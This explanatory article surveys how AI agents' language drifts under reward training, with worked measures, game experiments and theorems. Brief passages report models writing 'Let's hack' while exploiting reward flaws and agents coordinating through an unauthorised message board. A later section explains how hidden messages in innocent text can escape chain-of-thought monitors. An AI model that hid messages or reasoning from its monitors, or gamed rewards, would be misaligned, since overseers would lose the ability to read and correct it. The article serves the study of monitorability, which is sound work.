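# Measuring how AI agents' language drifts away from ordinary language during training

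## Background: trained agents, their messages and numbers for meaning

Language drift occurs when an AI agent's messages move away from ordinary human language during training. An agent here is an AI model that works through a task in steps, often with software tools or other agents, and writes text as it goes. Drift is easy to see when the grammar breaks down or the text falls into fragments. But the sentences can also stay fluent while their words slowly come to refer to something else, so a person may follow every sentence and still be wrong about what is happening. Since the late 2000s, computational linguists have built tools to find words whose meaning changed across decades of printed text, and researchers can apply the same tools to agents' messages.

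### From human text to reward

Most current agents start as a language model, a program that predicts text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training procedure. The model begins with random weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It receives a sequence of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A loss function measures how badly the model predicted the real sequence, and the training program then adjusts the weights to make that sequence a little more likely. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of mostly human writing. After this *pretraining*, the model continues text much as people would, and its use of words comes almost entirely from human usage.

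*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect examples of a task done well and train the model to imitate them. An example might contain the question "Five boxes hold twelve eggs each, and seven eggs break. How many whole eggs remain?", the working "5 × 12 = 60 eggs, minus 7 broken eggs", and the answer 53. The loss covers the working as well as the answer, so if the model gives "eggs" a low probability where the example uses it, the loss is higher and training increases that probability.

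In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own attempts instead of copying examples. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that it is used because, for many tasks, the right steps are hard to demonstrate but the result is easy to check. For example, a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run tests on a code patch. When a program does the checking, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3.

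For the egg problem, the checking program extracts the final number and compares it with 53. It ignores the working. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this in a formula. Write x for the prompt, z for the working and y for the correct answer. The reward that a model π can expect on that prompt is its probability of ending at y:

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) · π(z | x)

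The sum runs over every possible working z, and no term in it depends on whether a person could read z. A working that uses the word "boxes" for the broken eggs throughout and still arrives at 53 gets the same reward as the textbook version.

Training can still shape the working when the working isn't graded. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the working to the activations inside the network, which training also doesn't supervise directly but shapes through whatever they contribute to a rewarded answer. If writing "boxes" for broken eggs happened to make the rewarded answer, 53, slightly more likely, training would strengthen the habit.

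In practice, training often includes rewards that the formula leaves out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a checker can miss a correct answer because of its format, so modern systems often add a reward for the right format. Some developers also grade the steps themselves for length, validity or style, which Korbak and colleagues call process supervision. A format reward helps keep the layout in order, but it doesn't keep the word "eggs" referring to eggs.

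During a training run, developers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals. Sullivan and Koller treat an RLVR run as a sequence of checkpoints along which the expected reward never falls, a convenient simplification because most real runs are less regular. Checkpoints are useful for studying language because researchers can give each one the same prompts and compare how the model writes at different points in training.

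### What agents write, and why people read it

A *message* is any text an agent writes that another agent, a tool, a person or the agent itself later reads. Examples include a request to another agent to check a file, a query to a search engine and a closing summary for the user. The working in the egg problem is also a message, because each new token the model writes depends on the tokens before it. After writing "60 eggs", the model uses that figure in a later step. Models trained to reason write such working, called *reasoning text* or chain of thought, before they answer, often at great length.

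Researchers studied messages between agents well before current models. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), two agents had to exchange symbols to solve a shared reference game. Most of the languages they invented earned almost perfect reward, but people could not interpret them. Those agents started with no human language, so it is perhaps unsurprising that they didn't arrive at it. Agents built on pretrained models start with messages that anyone can read, and it is an open question how far reward moves those messages away from ordinary language. The question is now a practical one. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, describes reasoning models that collaborate with people and with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident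 in which agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

Korbak and colleagues make the best-known case for reading models' reasoning text. Their argument starts with the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. While a Transformer computes a single token, information passes through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. It can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the tokens already written. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. They also observe that pretraining leaves current models with a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do, so people can follow this text by default. Models may also reason in text when they don't need to, but a safeguard that relies on this habit alone is less robust.

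Reading an agent's reasoning text can give early warning of misbehavior. Models that exploited a flaw in their reward have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning text, and a second model reading that text can flag such a line before any harm follows. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this kind of monitoring can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. According to the British AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers now typically have one frontier agent review another's actions and reasoning text.

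The argument from the network's design establishes that the text contains information, but not that a human reader can extract it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle use its tokens with completely different meanings, which would defeat most monitoring. The case for monitoring therefore depends on the habit of ordinary usage left over from pretraining, which a reward for final answers gives the model no particular reason to keep. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers return to an earlier checkpoint if reasoning text becomes harder to monitor during training. This is sensible, but someone has to notice the change first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called for measurement standards in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), and by December 2026 the AI Security Institute was reporting that several of the properties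 that make systems monitorable had begun to weaken. Monitoring can become harder because a model leaves things out or because its words change meaning, and linguists have tools for measuring changes in meaning.

### Numbers for words and texts

Those instruments rest on the idea that a word's contexts reveal its meaning. Someone who reads that the brask slept on the windowsill, that the vet clipped the brask's claws, and that the brask ignored its dinner will be fairly sure that a brask is a pet, probably a cat, even though no dictionary lists the word. In *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts*, a survey of computational work on meaning change, Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues (2018) connect this approach with the linguist J. R. Firth's work of 1957. They write that historical work also assumes that if the words around a given word change, its meaning has changed.

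That assumption is useful but not fully reliable. Two of the survey's own examples, "Iraq" and "Syria", moved towards words about war after armed conflicts started there, though the names still referred to the same countries.

An *embedding* turns contexts into a list of numbers, computed so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The simplest kind just counts neighbours. Here are invented counts of how often three words occur near "horse" and near "engine" in some collection of text:

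| Word | Near "horse" | Near "engine" |
|---|---|---|
| cart | 8 | 1 |
| coach | 6 | 2 |
| van | 1 | 7 |

Each row is a tiny embedding that we can draw as an arrow on paper. *Cosine distance* measures how far two arrows differ in direction. To compute it, we multiply the two rows entry by entry, add up the products, divide by the product of the arrows' lengths, and subtract the result from 1. For "cart" and "coach" that gives 1 − (8·6 + 1·2) / (√65 · √40), or about 0.02. For "cart" and "van" it gives about 0.74. Because only direction matters, the distances for "cart" would stay the same if its counts were 80 and 10 in a collection ten times as large.

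Kutuzov and colleagues mention that "car" referred to vehicles without motors before the automobile was invented. Counts from old text would put the word near "cart", and counts from recent text would put it near "van". The distance between the two positions is a rough measure of how much the word's meaning has changed. Embeddings used in practice have hundreds of entries, which a neural network learns, and the entries have no labels like "horse". Two training runs produce different numbers even from identical text, so comparing embeddings from different periods takes extra steps. Language models can also produce a separate embedding for each occurrence of a word.

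*Perplexity* measures how surprising a whole text is to a given model. Greene defines the surprisal of a token as −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, in bits, so a token with probability ½ has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability ¼ has 2. Suppose a model reads "The shelf is clear" and gives the four words probabilities of ¼, 1/16, ½ and ½. The surprisals are 2, 4, 1 and 1 bits, and their average, the *cross-entropy*, is 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy, here 4, which is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words at each step. If the last word were "violin" instead, with a probability of 1/512, the cross-entropy would rise to 4 bits and the perplexity to 16.

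Perplexity can be used to look for drift by having one fixed outside model score text from successive checkpoints. Recent work uses it instead to compare different models on the same text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a shared measure of AI developers' progress, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse its logarithm for 13 OpenAI models on one fixed dataset.

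*KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* compares two sets of probabilities. For example, after the words "The shelf is", people might write "clear" half the time and "full" and "broken" a quarter of the time each, while a trained agent writes "clear" a quarter of the time, "full" half the time and "broken" a quarter of the time. The divergence from people to the agent is the sum, over the three words, of the human probability times log₂ of the human probability divided by the agent's. This gives ½·1 + ¼·(−1) + ¼·0 = 0.25 bits. If the two sets of probabilities were identical, the divergence would be zero. The order of comparison matters. If the agent never wrote "broken", the divergence from people to the agent would be infinite, because people would still use a word to which the agent gives zero probability, but the divergence from the agent to people would be finite.

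Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, averaged over prompts. This definition is useful for proving theorems, but they note that nobody can compute it because nobody has the full probabilities of human language. An earlier checkpoint can stand in for human language, but the result then measures distance from a model instead of from people. A figure of 0.25 bits also doesn't show whether the agent has begun to use "full" in a new way or the shelves really are fuller than they used to be.

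### Fluent text, changed meaning

For example, two agents might run a warehouse, where one reports on the shelves and the other sends deliveries. Early in training, "The shelf is clear" means that the shelf is empty, and the second agent sends a delivery. After long training, the first agent writes the same sentence when the shelf needs nothing, and the second, trained alongside it, sends nothing. The reward is still as high, and the sentence's perplexity under an outside model is still 4, because the wording is the same. But a supervisor who reads the log wrongly believes that the warehouse is running out of stock.

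Real cases are harder to interpret. Sullivan and Koller show a small model, trained by RLVR on school mathematics, working through a problem about dog grooming. The model conflates the cost of the grooming with the cost of the dog, which the problem never gives. They interpret this as a change in what the terms refer to, but it could equally be a mistake that small models make anyway, and one example isn't enough to tell which. The case for a new usage would be much stronger if the model repeatedly used "the cost of the dog" to mean the grooming bill at late checkpoints but not at early ones.

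Historians of language know this difficulty from old books. A novel from 1900 may describe a gay party in ordinary grammar, and a reader today may not realize that the word meant "cheerful". Linguists detect such changes by collecting hundreds of uses of a word from each period and comparing the text around them. They cannot ask a reader from 1900 what a sentence meant, but a researcher studying agents can load an old checkpoint and test how it interprets a message.

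## What counts as drift: form, meaning and use

A message can move away from ordinary language in its grammar, in what its words refer to, or in what the reader takes from it. One can change without the others, as with the warehouse agent's "The shelf is clear", so each needs its own measure. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) distinguished syntactic from semantic drift in an experiment where two translation agents worked through an intermediate language. A penalty for text that didn't look like English reduced the drift somewhat, but the messages still didn't match the originals in meaning. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used the name "structural" for syntactic drift and added pragmatic drift. The three terms mean the following:

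- *Structural drift* is a loss of fluency or grammar.
- *Semantic drift* is a change in what words or sentences refer to, whether or not they still read well.
- *Pragmatic drift* is a gap between what a human would take a message to convey and what the trained receiver takes from it.

Other authors use the same terms for changes that can occur without any word changing its meaning. In *Agent Drift* (2026), "semantic drift" means that an agent's output strays from its original task, for example when a financial agent's reports shift from risks to opportunities. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) uses "structural drift" for a change in the pattern of exchange between agents.

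*Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) compares drift in agents with the drift that the linguist Edward Sapir described in human dialects, where changes accumulate in one direction. In both cases speakers adapt to each other. But when a human language changes, most of its readers change with it, whereas two agents can change their language together during one training run, and their supervisors may no longer understand it.

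### The image-guessing game

Lazaridou and colleagues studied drift with a two-player game. A speaker and a listener see the same two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker sends a sentence, and the listener picks a scene. The speaker's reward is 1 if the listener picks correctly and −1 otherwise. The scenes come from a collection of 10,000, each with about six human captions.

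People can play this game well in plain English. On difficult pairs, where the two scenes were similar, a human listener chose correctly 81% of the time when a human speaker sent a random caption of the target. That rose to 97% when the speaker could see both scenes and choose the most useful caption.

The researchers then trained several artificial speakers, each alongside its own artificial listener. One learned only to imitate captions. Others trained on captions first and then on the reward, with or without a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities, or on captions and reward together. The two "rerankers" left the captioning model unchanged and learned only which of 20 sampled captions to send. One did this by predicting which scene a listener would choose. The last speaker had no human language and invented messages from 100 symbols. People then played as listeners,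 giving 400 answers per speaker. Most sessions mixed the speakers to keep people from getting used to one speaker's habits.

These are the results on difficult pairs:

| Speaker | Fluency score | Fit to the target | Success with trained listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | −8.63 | −7.72 | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | −442.00 | −279.55 | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 79% | 69% |
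| Captions and reward together | −18.08 | −19.67 | 94% | 71% |
| Reranker | −10.18 | −8.79 | 92% | 81% |
| Reranker that predicts the listener | −10.02 | −8.59 | 83% | 86% |
| Reward only, invented symbols | – | – | 98% | 50% |

The fluency score measures structural drift as log p(m), the logarithm of the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the message m. A lower score means more drift. The speaker trained on reward without a penalty wrote "it is camping camping ..." and scored −442. Its listener still chose correctly 82% of the time, so the broken text carried information.

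The researchers measured semantic drift with log p(m | i), the log probability of the message m under a model that also receives the target image i. A fluent sentence about the wrong scene should score badly, but so does a broken sentence about the right one, which is why "camping camping" scores very badly in both columns. They also measured the share of a message's content words that occur in human captions of the target, which was 73% for a captions-only speaker and 33% for the "camping" speaker.

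Their example of a changed word is "the tent is in the tree", from a reranker that sometimes used "tree" for the ground. This could be a new use of the word or a bad choice of caption, and, as with the dog-grooming problem, one example isn't enough to tell which.

The measure of pragmatic drift is the trained listener's success rate minus the human listener's. For the invented symbols, the difference was 48 percentage points, with people at chance. People couldn't read that language at all, so the researchers also tested for pragmatic drift separately from drift in form and meaning. They had a reranker choose only among human-written captions of the target, so every message was fluent and true. When only the reranker learned from the reward, the trained listener scored 88% and people scored 92%. When both agents' image-processing networks also learned, the trained listener rose to 96% and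 people fell to 88%.

In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something narrower, such as a yellow hat, or even a difference in pixel brightness. The gap between the trained listener's accuracy and people's changed mostly because the listener improved, so the pair had mainly added a private meaning while keeping the ordinary one.

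Zero isn't a safe baseline for the gap, though, because the gap also depends on how well the artificial listener understands English. When the speaker was a simple program that learned nothing and sent the most distinctive human caption, the trained listener scored 73% and people scored 87%. The gap was −14 points even though the speaker couldn't have drifted. A weak listener could also hide real pragmatic drift by lowering the gap.

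### Telling a new meaning from a mistake

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, looked for repeated changes of meaning in a strategy game where an instructor sends commands to an executor. The instructor could send only the 500 commands that human players had written most often, so structural drift was impossible. After the two trained together to win, the executor sometimes built a different unit from the one in the command. The meaning of "swordman" shifted more than most. The researchers attribute this to spearmen being slightly stronger in the game, which means that an executor that builds spearmen when told to build swordmen tends to win more.

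*NeLLCom-Lex* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of such shifts. Its agents first learned English colour names from human choices, then played a game for reward in which a listener picks one colour out of three. For each name, the researchers averaged the coordinates, in a standard colour space, of every colour the agent gave that name. They then measured the distance from this average to the same average for people. The mean distance over all names was 20.3 after imitation and 47.3 after reward training. In another experiment, an agent called one colour "olive" before reward training and "gray" afterwards, while people call it "sage".

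This is a better measure of semantic drift than log p(m | i), because it follows each word and grammar cannot affect it. However, the average covers only the names an agent uses, and reward training raised the number of names used from about 13 to 35. Some of the increase in the average may therefore come from names that the agents had barely used before.

### One number for everything

In symbols, the definition from which Sullivan and Koller prove that training for reward puts no limit on drift is:

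LD(π) = E_{x ~ P_X} [ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

- π is the model and x is a prompt.
- P is the human language distribution, the probability of every combination of prompt, working and answer in human use.
- P_X is the part of P that covers prompts, and x ~ P_X means that prompts occur with their human frequencies.
- P(· | x) gives the probability of each pair of working and answer that people might write for prompt x, and π(· | x) gives the model's probabilities for the same pairs.
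- D_KL is the KL divergence from people to the model, and E is the average over prompts.

The order of comparison can make a harmless preference for one word count as more drift than frequent gibberish. Suppose a model writes exactly as people do nine times out of ten and otherwise produces gibberish that nobody would write. The model then gives every human text 0.9 times its human probability, and the drift is log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. Now suppose people call a shelf "empty" or "bare" equally often, while the model writes "empty" 99% of the time. The drift is ½·log₂(0.5/0.99) + ½·log₂(0.5/0.01), or about 2.33 bits, roughly fifteen times as much.

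The definition also covers answers, so a model that solves problems most people get wrong counts as having drifted even if its English is perfect. Sullivan and Koller defend this by arguing that if a model kept writing people's mistaken workings but followed them with correct answers, it must be interpreting those workings in a new way. They may be right, but the model might also be ignoring the workings and finding the answers some other way. The single number doesn't distinguish between these cases or show whether form, meaning or use has changed.

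### Swapping "left" and "right"

Suppose a guide agent can see which of two drawers holds a key, and a fetcher agent, which cannot, opens one of them. The key is in each drawer half the time. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the fetcher finds the key and 0 otherwise. Early in training they use "left" and "right" as people do, but by a late checkpoint they have swapped the meanings of the two words.

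| Checkpoint | Key is in | Guide writes | Fetcher opens | A person would open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | left drawer | "The key is on the left" | left drawer | left drawer |
| Early | right drawer | "The key is on the right" | right drawer | right drawer |
| Late | left drawer | "The key is on the right" | left drawer | right drawer |
| Late | right drawer | "The key is on the left" | right drawer | left drawer |

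Fluency is unchanged. Suppose an outside language model gives the "left" sentence a log₂ probability of −5 and the "right" sentence −7. Each sentence makes up half the messages at both checkpoints, so the average is −6 at both. If the key were in the left drawer 80% of the time, the average would fall from −5.4 to −6.6, but only because "right" had become more frequent.

The pair also still succeeds. Jacob and colleagues analyse a game of this type, with the messages "push red" and "push blue", and write the expected reward as

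Σ p(o) · I(m | o) · E(a | m) · R(o, a)

The sum runs over every observation o, message m and action a. p(o) is the probability of the observation, I(m | o) is the instructor's probability of sending the message, and E(a | m) is the executor's probability of taking the action. The reward R depends on the observation and the action but not on the message. For the drawers, the early checkpoint gives ½·1·1·1 + ½·1·1·1 = 1. At the late checkpoint both agents have changed, so the sum is still 1. If a person then replaces the fetcher, the probability of opening the correct drawer is 0 for both observations, so the reward is 0.

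The person is wrong every time with the swapped messages. With the invented symbols, people were wrong half the time, which is chance, because they got no information from them. The swapped messages contain all the information a person needs, so someone who knew about the swap would find the key every time.

This is semantic drift, because each word now refers to the other side. It also produces the largest possible pragmatic gap, 100 percentage points. "Mike has a hat" is a purer case of pragmatic drift because the sentence is still true in English, whereas a swapped message is false.

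Sullivan and Koller's number would depend on what the prompt includes. If the prompt gives the key's position, people always write one sentence and the late guide never writes it, so the divergence is infinite. If it doesn't, people and the guide both write each sentence half the time, so the divergence is zero. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, states the general rule behind this, that processing two sets of data in the same way, including discarding part of each record, can never increase the divergence between them.

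Asking the agents wouldn't reveal the swap either. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes regular audits in which agents judge whether a term applies to recent events, and a rise in disagreement marks the term as unreliable. This would work if the guide alone had changed, but a guide and a fetcher that have swapped the words together still agree perfectly.

### Hard cases

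DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, switches between English and Chinese in its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller leave open whether such mixing is drift, since bilingual people do it too. When the task is in English and the readers speak English, it is reasonable to call the mixing structural drift, because people would normally stay in English. As long as the Chinese words keep their Chinese meanings, the mixing isn't semantic drift, and a bilingual supervisor can still follow the reasoning.

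Shorthand like "60 eggs, −7, so 53" drops most of the grammar, but any reader can put it back. Such shorthand is mild structural drift if the agent abbreviates more than people do in their own notes. If "−7" came to mean "check the eggs again", that would be semantic drift.

Technical jargon should be compared with the language of people doing the same work, and by that standard it often isn't drift. Sullivan and Koller give an example of what users call "Claudish", the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." A plain version is "Only owners can merge." Programmers already say "land" for adding a change to a shared codebase, so that word hasn't drifted. "Owner-gated" is less common, but readers can infer its meaning from its parts. A new term becomes a problem when readers can't work out its meaning from ordinary or professional usage.

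A change of topic isn't drift either. An agent that moves from furniture orders to databases will use "table" in a new sense, as a person would. Sullivan and Koller allow for this by letting the human distribution depend on the task. Otherwise, they would count the new topic as drift.

Meaningless repetition, such as "camping camping", is structural drift. Sullivan and Koller exclude repetition that merely exploits a flawed reward, because they want to study new language that is coherent in its own way. The distinction is useful but hard to apply just by reading the messages, since the listener paired with the "camping" speaker did much better than chance. A researcher could test whether the repetition has become a code by shortening it and seeing whether the listener's choices change.

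A message hidden inside innocent text is the hardest case for the single number. An agent might open its reports with "Hello" when stock is low and "Hi" when it is high, while people choose between the two at random. Cachin treats finding such messages as a statistical test and measures their secrecy by the KL divergence between innocent text and text that hides a message. At zero, an observer who sees only the text can do no better than guess. At 0.25 bits, an observer who never raises a false alarm will still miss at least 84% of hidden messages (2^−0.25). So a perfectly hidden message involves no structural drift, and its visible words keep their meanings. But if training produced it, it is pragmatic drift, even if the agents aren't trying to conceal anything, because the receiver learns about the stock from what a human reader sees as just a greeting. To find the pattern, an investigator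 has to compare the greetings with what the sender knew about the stock.

Finally, reasoning text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model may reach 53 early and write out the egg calculation afterwards. It may also use the extra tokens for hidden computation that depends little on the words themselves. Neither is drift, because "eggs" still refers to eggs and the working is a poor account of what happened. Sullivan and Koller checked their own models for both by cutting workings short, to see whether the answer was already settled, and by replacing workings with others of similar length from different problems. If replacing the text makes no difference, the answer didn't depend on the words. If the answer does depend on them, but in a way no English speaker would predict, semantic drift is a much better explanation.

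## Why training for reward changes an agent's language

A reward for success depends on what the agents achieve, so any wording that the sender and the receiver both handle correctly earns as much as English. The guide and the fetcher who swapped "left" and "right" find the key as often as before. Reward therefore doesn't keep the agents' language from changing, but this doesn't explain why it would change. Agents built on pretrained models already share English, and if only one of them changes how it uses a word, the pair usually loses reward. Some other cause has to change how both agents use the language, and experiments since 2019 have found several.

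### How two agents end up with swapped words

Jacob and colleagues worked out mathematically when reward leads a pair to swap two words. In the drawer game, suppose the guide uses "left" and "right" in the ordinary way with probability p, and the fetcher interprets them in the ordinary way with probability q. The fetcher opens the correct drawer if both follow English or if both reverse it, so the expected reward is

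J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Training moves each probability in the direction that raises J. The slopes are

∂J/∂p = 2q − 1 and ∂J/∂q = 2p − 1

(Jacob and colleagues use half these values, which changes only the speed of learning.) The guide therefore moves towards English only if the fetcher follows English more than half the time, and the fetcher moves towards English only if the guide uses it more than half the time. During training, the gap between p and q shrinks, while p + q moves further from 1. The pair ends up speaking English if p + q starts above 1, and with the words swapped if it starts below 1.

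For example, if the fetcher starts with a decent grasp of English (q = 0.7) and the guide with a poor one (p = 0.2), the sum is 0.9, so both probabilities fall to 0. The fetcher unlearns English because the guide's English was poor, even as the reward rises from 0.38 to 1.

But the same result predicts that a pair starting at p = q = 0.95 will become more faithful to English. Pretrained agents probably start near there for common words. In this model, a reward that ignores wording isn't enough to make competent speakers drift, and the words at risk are those that one of the agents handles badly at the start, such as rare words or words from an unfamiliar field. The model is very simple, with two words and one adjustable number per agent, so I wouldn't treat it as a forecast for large models.

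In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) ran a larger game of this kind. Each object has five properties, each with five possible values. A sender describes an object using one word per property, and a receiver reconstructs it. The researchers first taught the agents a fixed language of 25 words using only 10 of the 3,125 possible objects, so the agents got about 65% of the language right. They then trained the pair on the task and tracked two scores on unseen objects. The *language score* is the share of the sender's words that match the original language. The *task score* is the share of properties that the receiver recovers.

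Both scores rose, but the task score ended higher, so the receiver understood some words that were wrong in the original language. This fits the drawer analysis fairly well. Most words that the pair already shared became more reliable, and some of the others settled on new meanings. In one case, though, the correct word for a property value started as the most probable choice, and a neighbouring word still gradually replaced it.

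### Translating through English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela trained one agent to translate French sentences into English and another to translate that English into German. They first trained each agent separately on translated talks, then trained both together on captions of photographs. The first agent's reward was the log probability that the second agent gave to the correct German sentence. The reward did not score the English itself, but every caption had a human English version, so the researchers could measure how far the agent's English had drifted from it.

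They scored both languages with BLEU, a measure of how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference, on a scale up to 100. Lu and colleagues later repeated the game. These are the results from both studies:

| Study | Training on captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Lee and colleagues | Receiver only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
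| Lee and colleagues | Both agents, length limit | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Lu and colleagues | None | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Lu and colleagues | Receiver only | 29.39 | 22.02 |
| Lu and colleagues | Both agents | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| Lu and colleagues | Both agents, length limit | 23.41 | 26.94 |
| Lu and colleagues | Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the German score rose by about 8 points while the English score fell by about 15. When only the receiver trained, so that the English couldn't change, the German score still rose by 6 points. Most of the gain therefore came from the receiver adapting to captions, and only the remaining 2 points or so came with drift in the English.

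The drifted messages were often repetitive because training gave the sender no incentive to stop writing, so Lee and colleagues limited each message to the length of the French sentence. Even so, one message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several more times. The receiver still produced a German sentence about an older man. In another run, the sender used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences whose English reference contained "child". Because the substitution recurred and nothing in the training data linked the two words, it is much better evidence of semantic drift than a single odd caption. In the published examples, the receiver correctly translated "punk" as "kind", the German for "child".

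The size of the drift also depended on the training method. With the same length limit, the English score fell by 15 points in Lee and colleagues' experiment and by 6 in Lu and colleagues'. Lee and colleagues gave the sender one score per sentence, which is a noisy signal, while Lu and colleagues passed the receiver's error back through the individual words. The noise may explain part of the difference, though the two studies also started from different models.

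Lu and colleagues' remedy, *seeded iterated learning*, repeats a short cycle. They copy the current agent, train the copy for reward, and have the copy write a set of messages. The original agent then learns to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps. The idea comes from research on how languages pass between generations, where learners tend to pick up the regular parts of a language and lose the irregular ones. In the translation game, the method kept the English score at its starting level and gave the best German score in the study.

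When the researchers stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went back to ordinary reward training, the English score fell sharply each time while the German kept improving. So reward training was still causing drift late in training, not just in the first few steps.

A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), examined that pressure more directly. The researchers trained agents on the task and on human translations at the same time, and compared the directions in which the two objectives changed the sender's weights. For most of the run the directions were unrelated, as expected if the reward neither favors nor penalizes ordinary English. They began to oppose each other when the English score collapsed. Weighting the human text more heavily only delayed the collapse. The researchers suspect that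 the mismatch between the talks and the captions caused the conflict, so the result may not apply to English in general.

### When a new meaning earns more

A word's meaning can also change because the new meaning earns more reward, as probably happened with "swordman" in Jacob and colleagues' strategy game. The drawer analysis doesn't cover this case because both of its conventions earn the same reward.

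Their remedy was to train one executor with several instructors, each playing under different rules. The drawer game shows why this can work. If we add a second guide whose key is always in the drawer that the fetcher should leave shut, the same message from that guide calls for the opposite action. When both guides start with the same habits, their mistakes pull the fetcher in opposite directions and cancel out. The guides then adapt to the fetcher, and their improved messages strengthen whatever interpretation it started with. Jacob and colleagues proved that, in this setting, a fetcher that starts with q above ½ always keeps the ordinary meanings, however bad the guides are. The proof depends on the guides starting out identical and on the two tasks being exact opposites.

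The strategy game has no such symmetry. The researchers first trained the agents to imitate people, using 76,045 pairs of instructions and actions from 5,392 games, and then rewarded them for winning. In the multitask version, they changed which units were strong against which others, so a misreading that helped under one set of rules could hurt under another. These are the win rates under the original rules:

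| Executor's reward training | With its own instructor | With an instructor that only imitated people |
|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Three sets of rules | 76.5% | 60.7% |

Jacob and colleagues take the right-hand column as evidence that multitask training reduces drift, since an executor whose language had drifted should do badly with an instructor whose language hadn't. But both executors lost about the same amount when they changed partners (17 and 16 percentage points), so the multitask executor may simply have been the better player.

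A direct count of actions is more convincing. The researchers ordered the executors to build particular units and recorded what they built. For each unit, they calculated the share of orders for which the executor built something else, then added these shares up. The total was 2.98 after training on one set of rules and 1.98 after training on three. Multitask training reduced the mismatch by a third, but a lot remained. The researchers give no total for the executor before reward training, so some of the remaining mismatch may be ordinary error that was already there.

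### What Sullivan and Koller proved

All of these experiments used small networks that sent short messages to each other. Sullivan and Koller asked whether a single language model's reasoning text can drift under RLVR. They proved three theorems about LD(π), their KL measure of drift, assuming that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has a nonzero probability, both in human use and in every model.

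**Theorem 1** states that RLVR allows unlimited drift. For any starting model π₀,

sup LD(πₙ) = ∞

where the supremum, or least upper limit, covers every sequence of checkpoints π₀, …, πₙ along which the expected reward never falls.

The proof constructs such a sequence. For the egg problem, it uses an imaginary model that always writes the working people would be least likely to write, perhaps a string of random symbols, and then answers 53, which earns full reward. Checkpoint n behaves like this imaginary model with probability n/(n + 1) and like the original model otherwise. As n grows, the expected reward never falls, but every ordinary working becomes rarer and rarer, so the drift grows without limit, though slowly. To add 10 bits of drift, the model must write the random symbols about 1,023 times out of 1,024.

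Theorem 1 shows only that the strange sequence is possible. Its proof doesn't involve a training algorithm or show that this sequence is more likely than one in which the model keeps writing good English. Sullivan and Koller write that RLVR doesn't in itself cause drift, and they cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

**Theorem 2** states that supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, has a limit. For any human distribution, starting model and set of training examples, there is a finite number γ such that

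sup LD(πₙ) ≤ γ

for every sequence of checkpoints along which the loss on the examples never rises. The reason is that the loss ties the model to the examples, and the distance between the examples and human language is fixed.

The limit γ is finite but can still be very large, because its formula includes the largest ratio between a text's probability in human use and its probability in the training examples. If even one text is 1,000 times more likely in human use than in the examples, γ is already above 1,400 bits. Far larger ratios are easy to reach, because a whole working is a long string of tokens. Sullivan and Koller accept that some fine-tuning run could drift more than some RLVR run on the same task. The theorem also gives little assurance that a model's language will stay ordinary if the examples themselves are strange, for instance because a drifted model wrote them.

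**Theorem 3** is the most ambitious. It states that a limit on drift always limits reward. Write B(ε) for the set of all models whose drift is at most ε, and R(π) for the expected reward. Then for every ε ≥ 0 there is some larger δ such that

max R(π) over B(δ) > max R(π) over B(ε)

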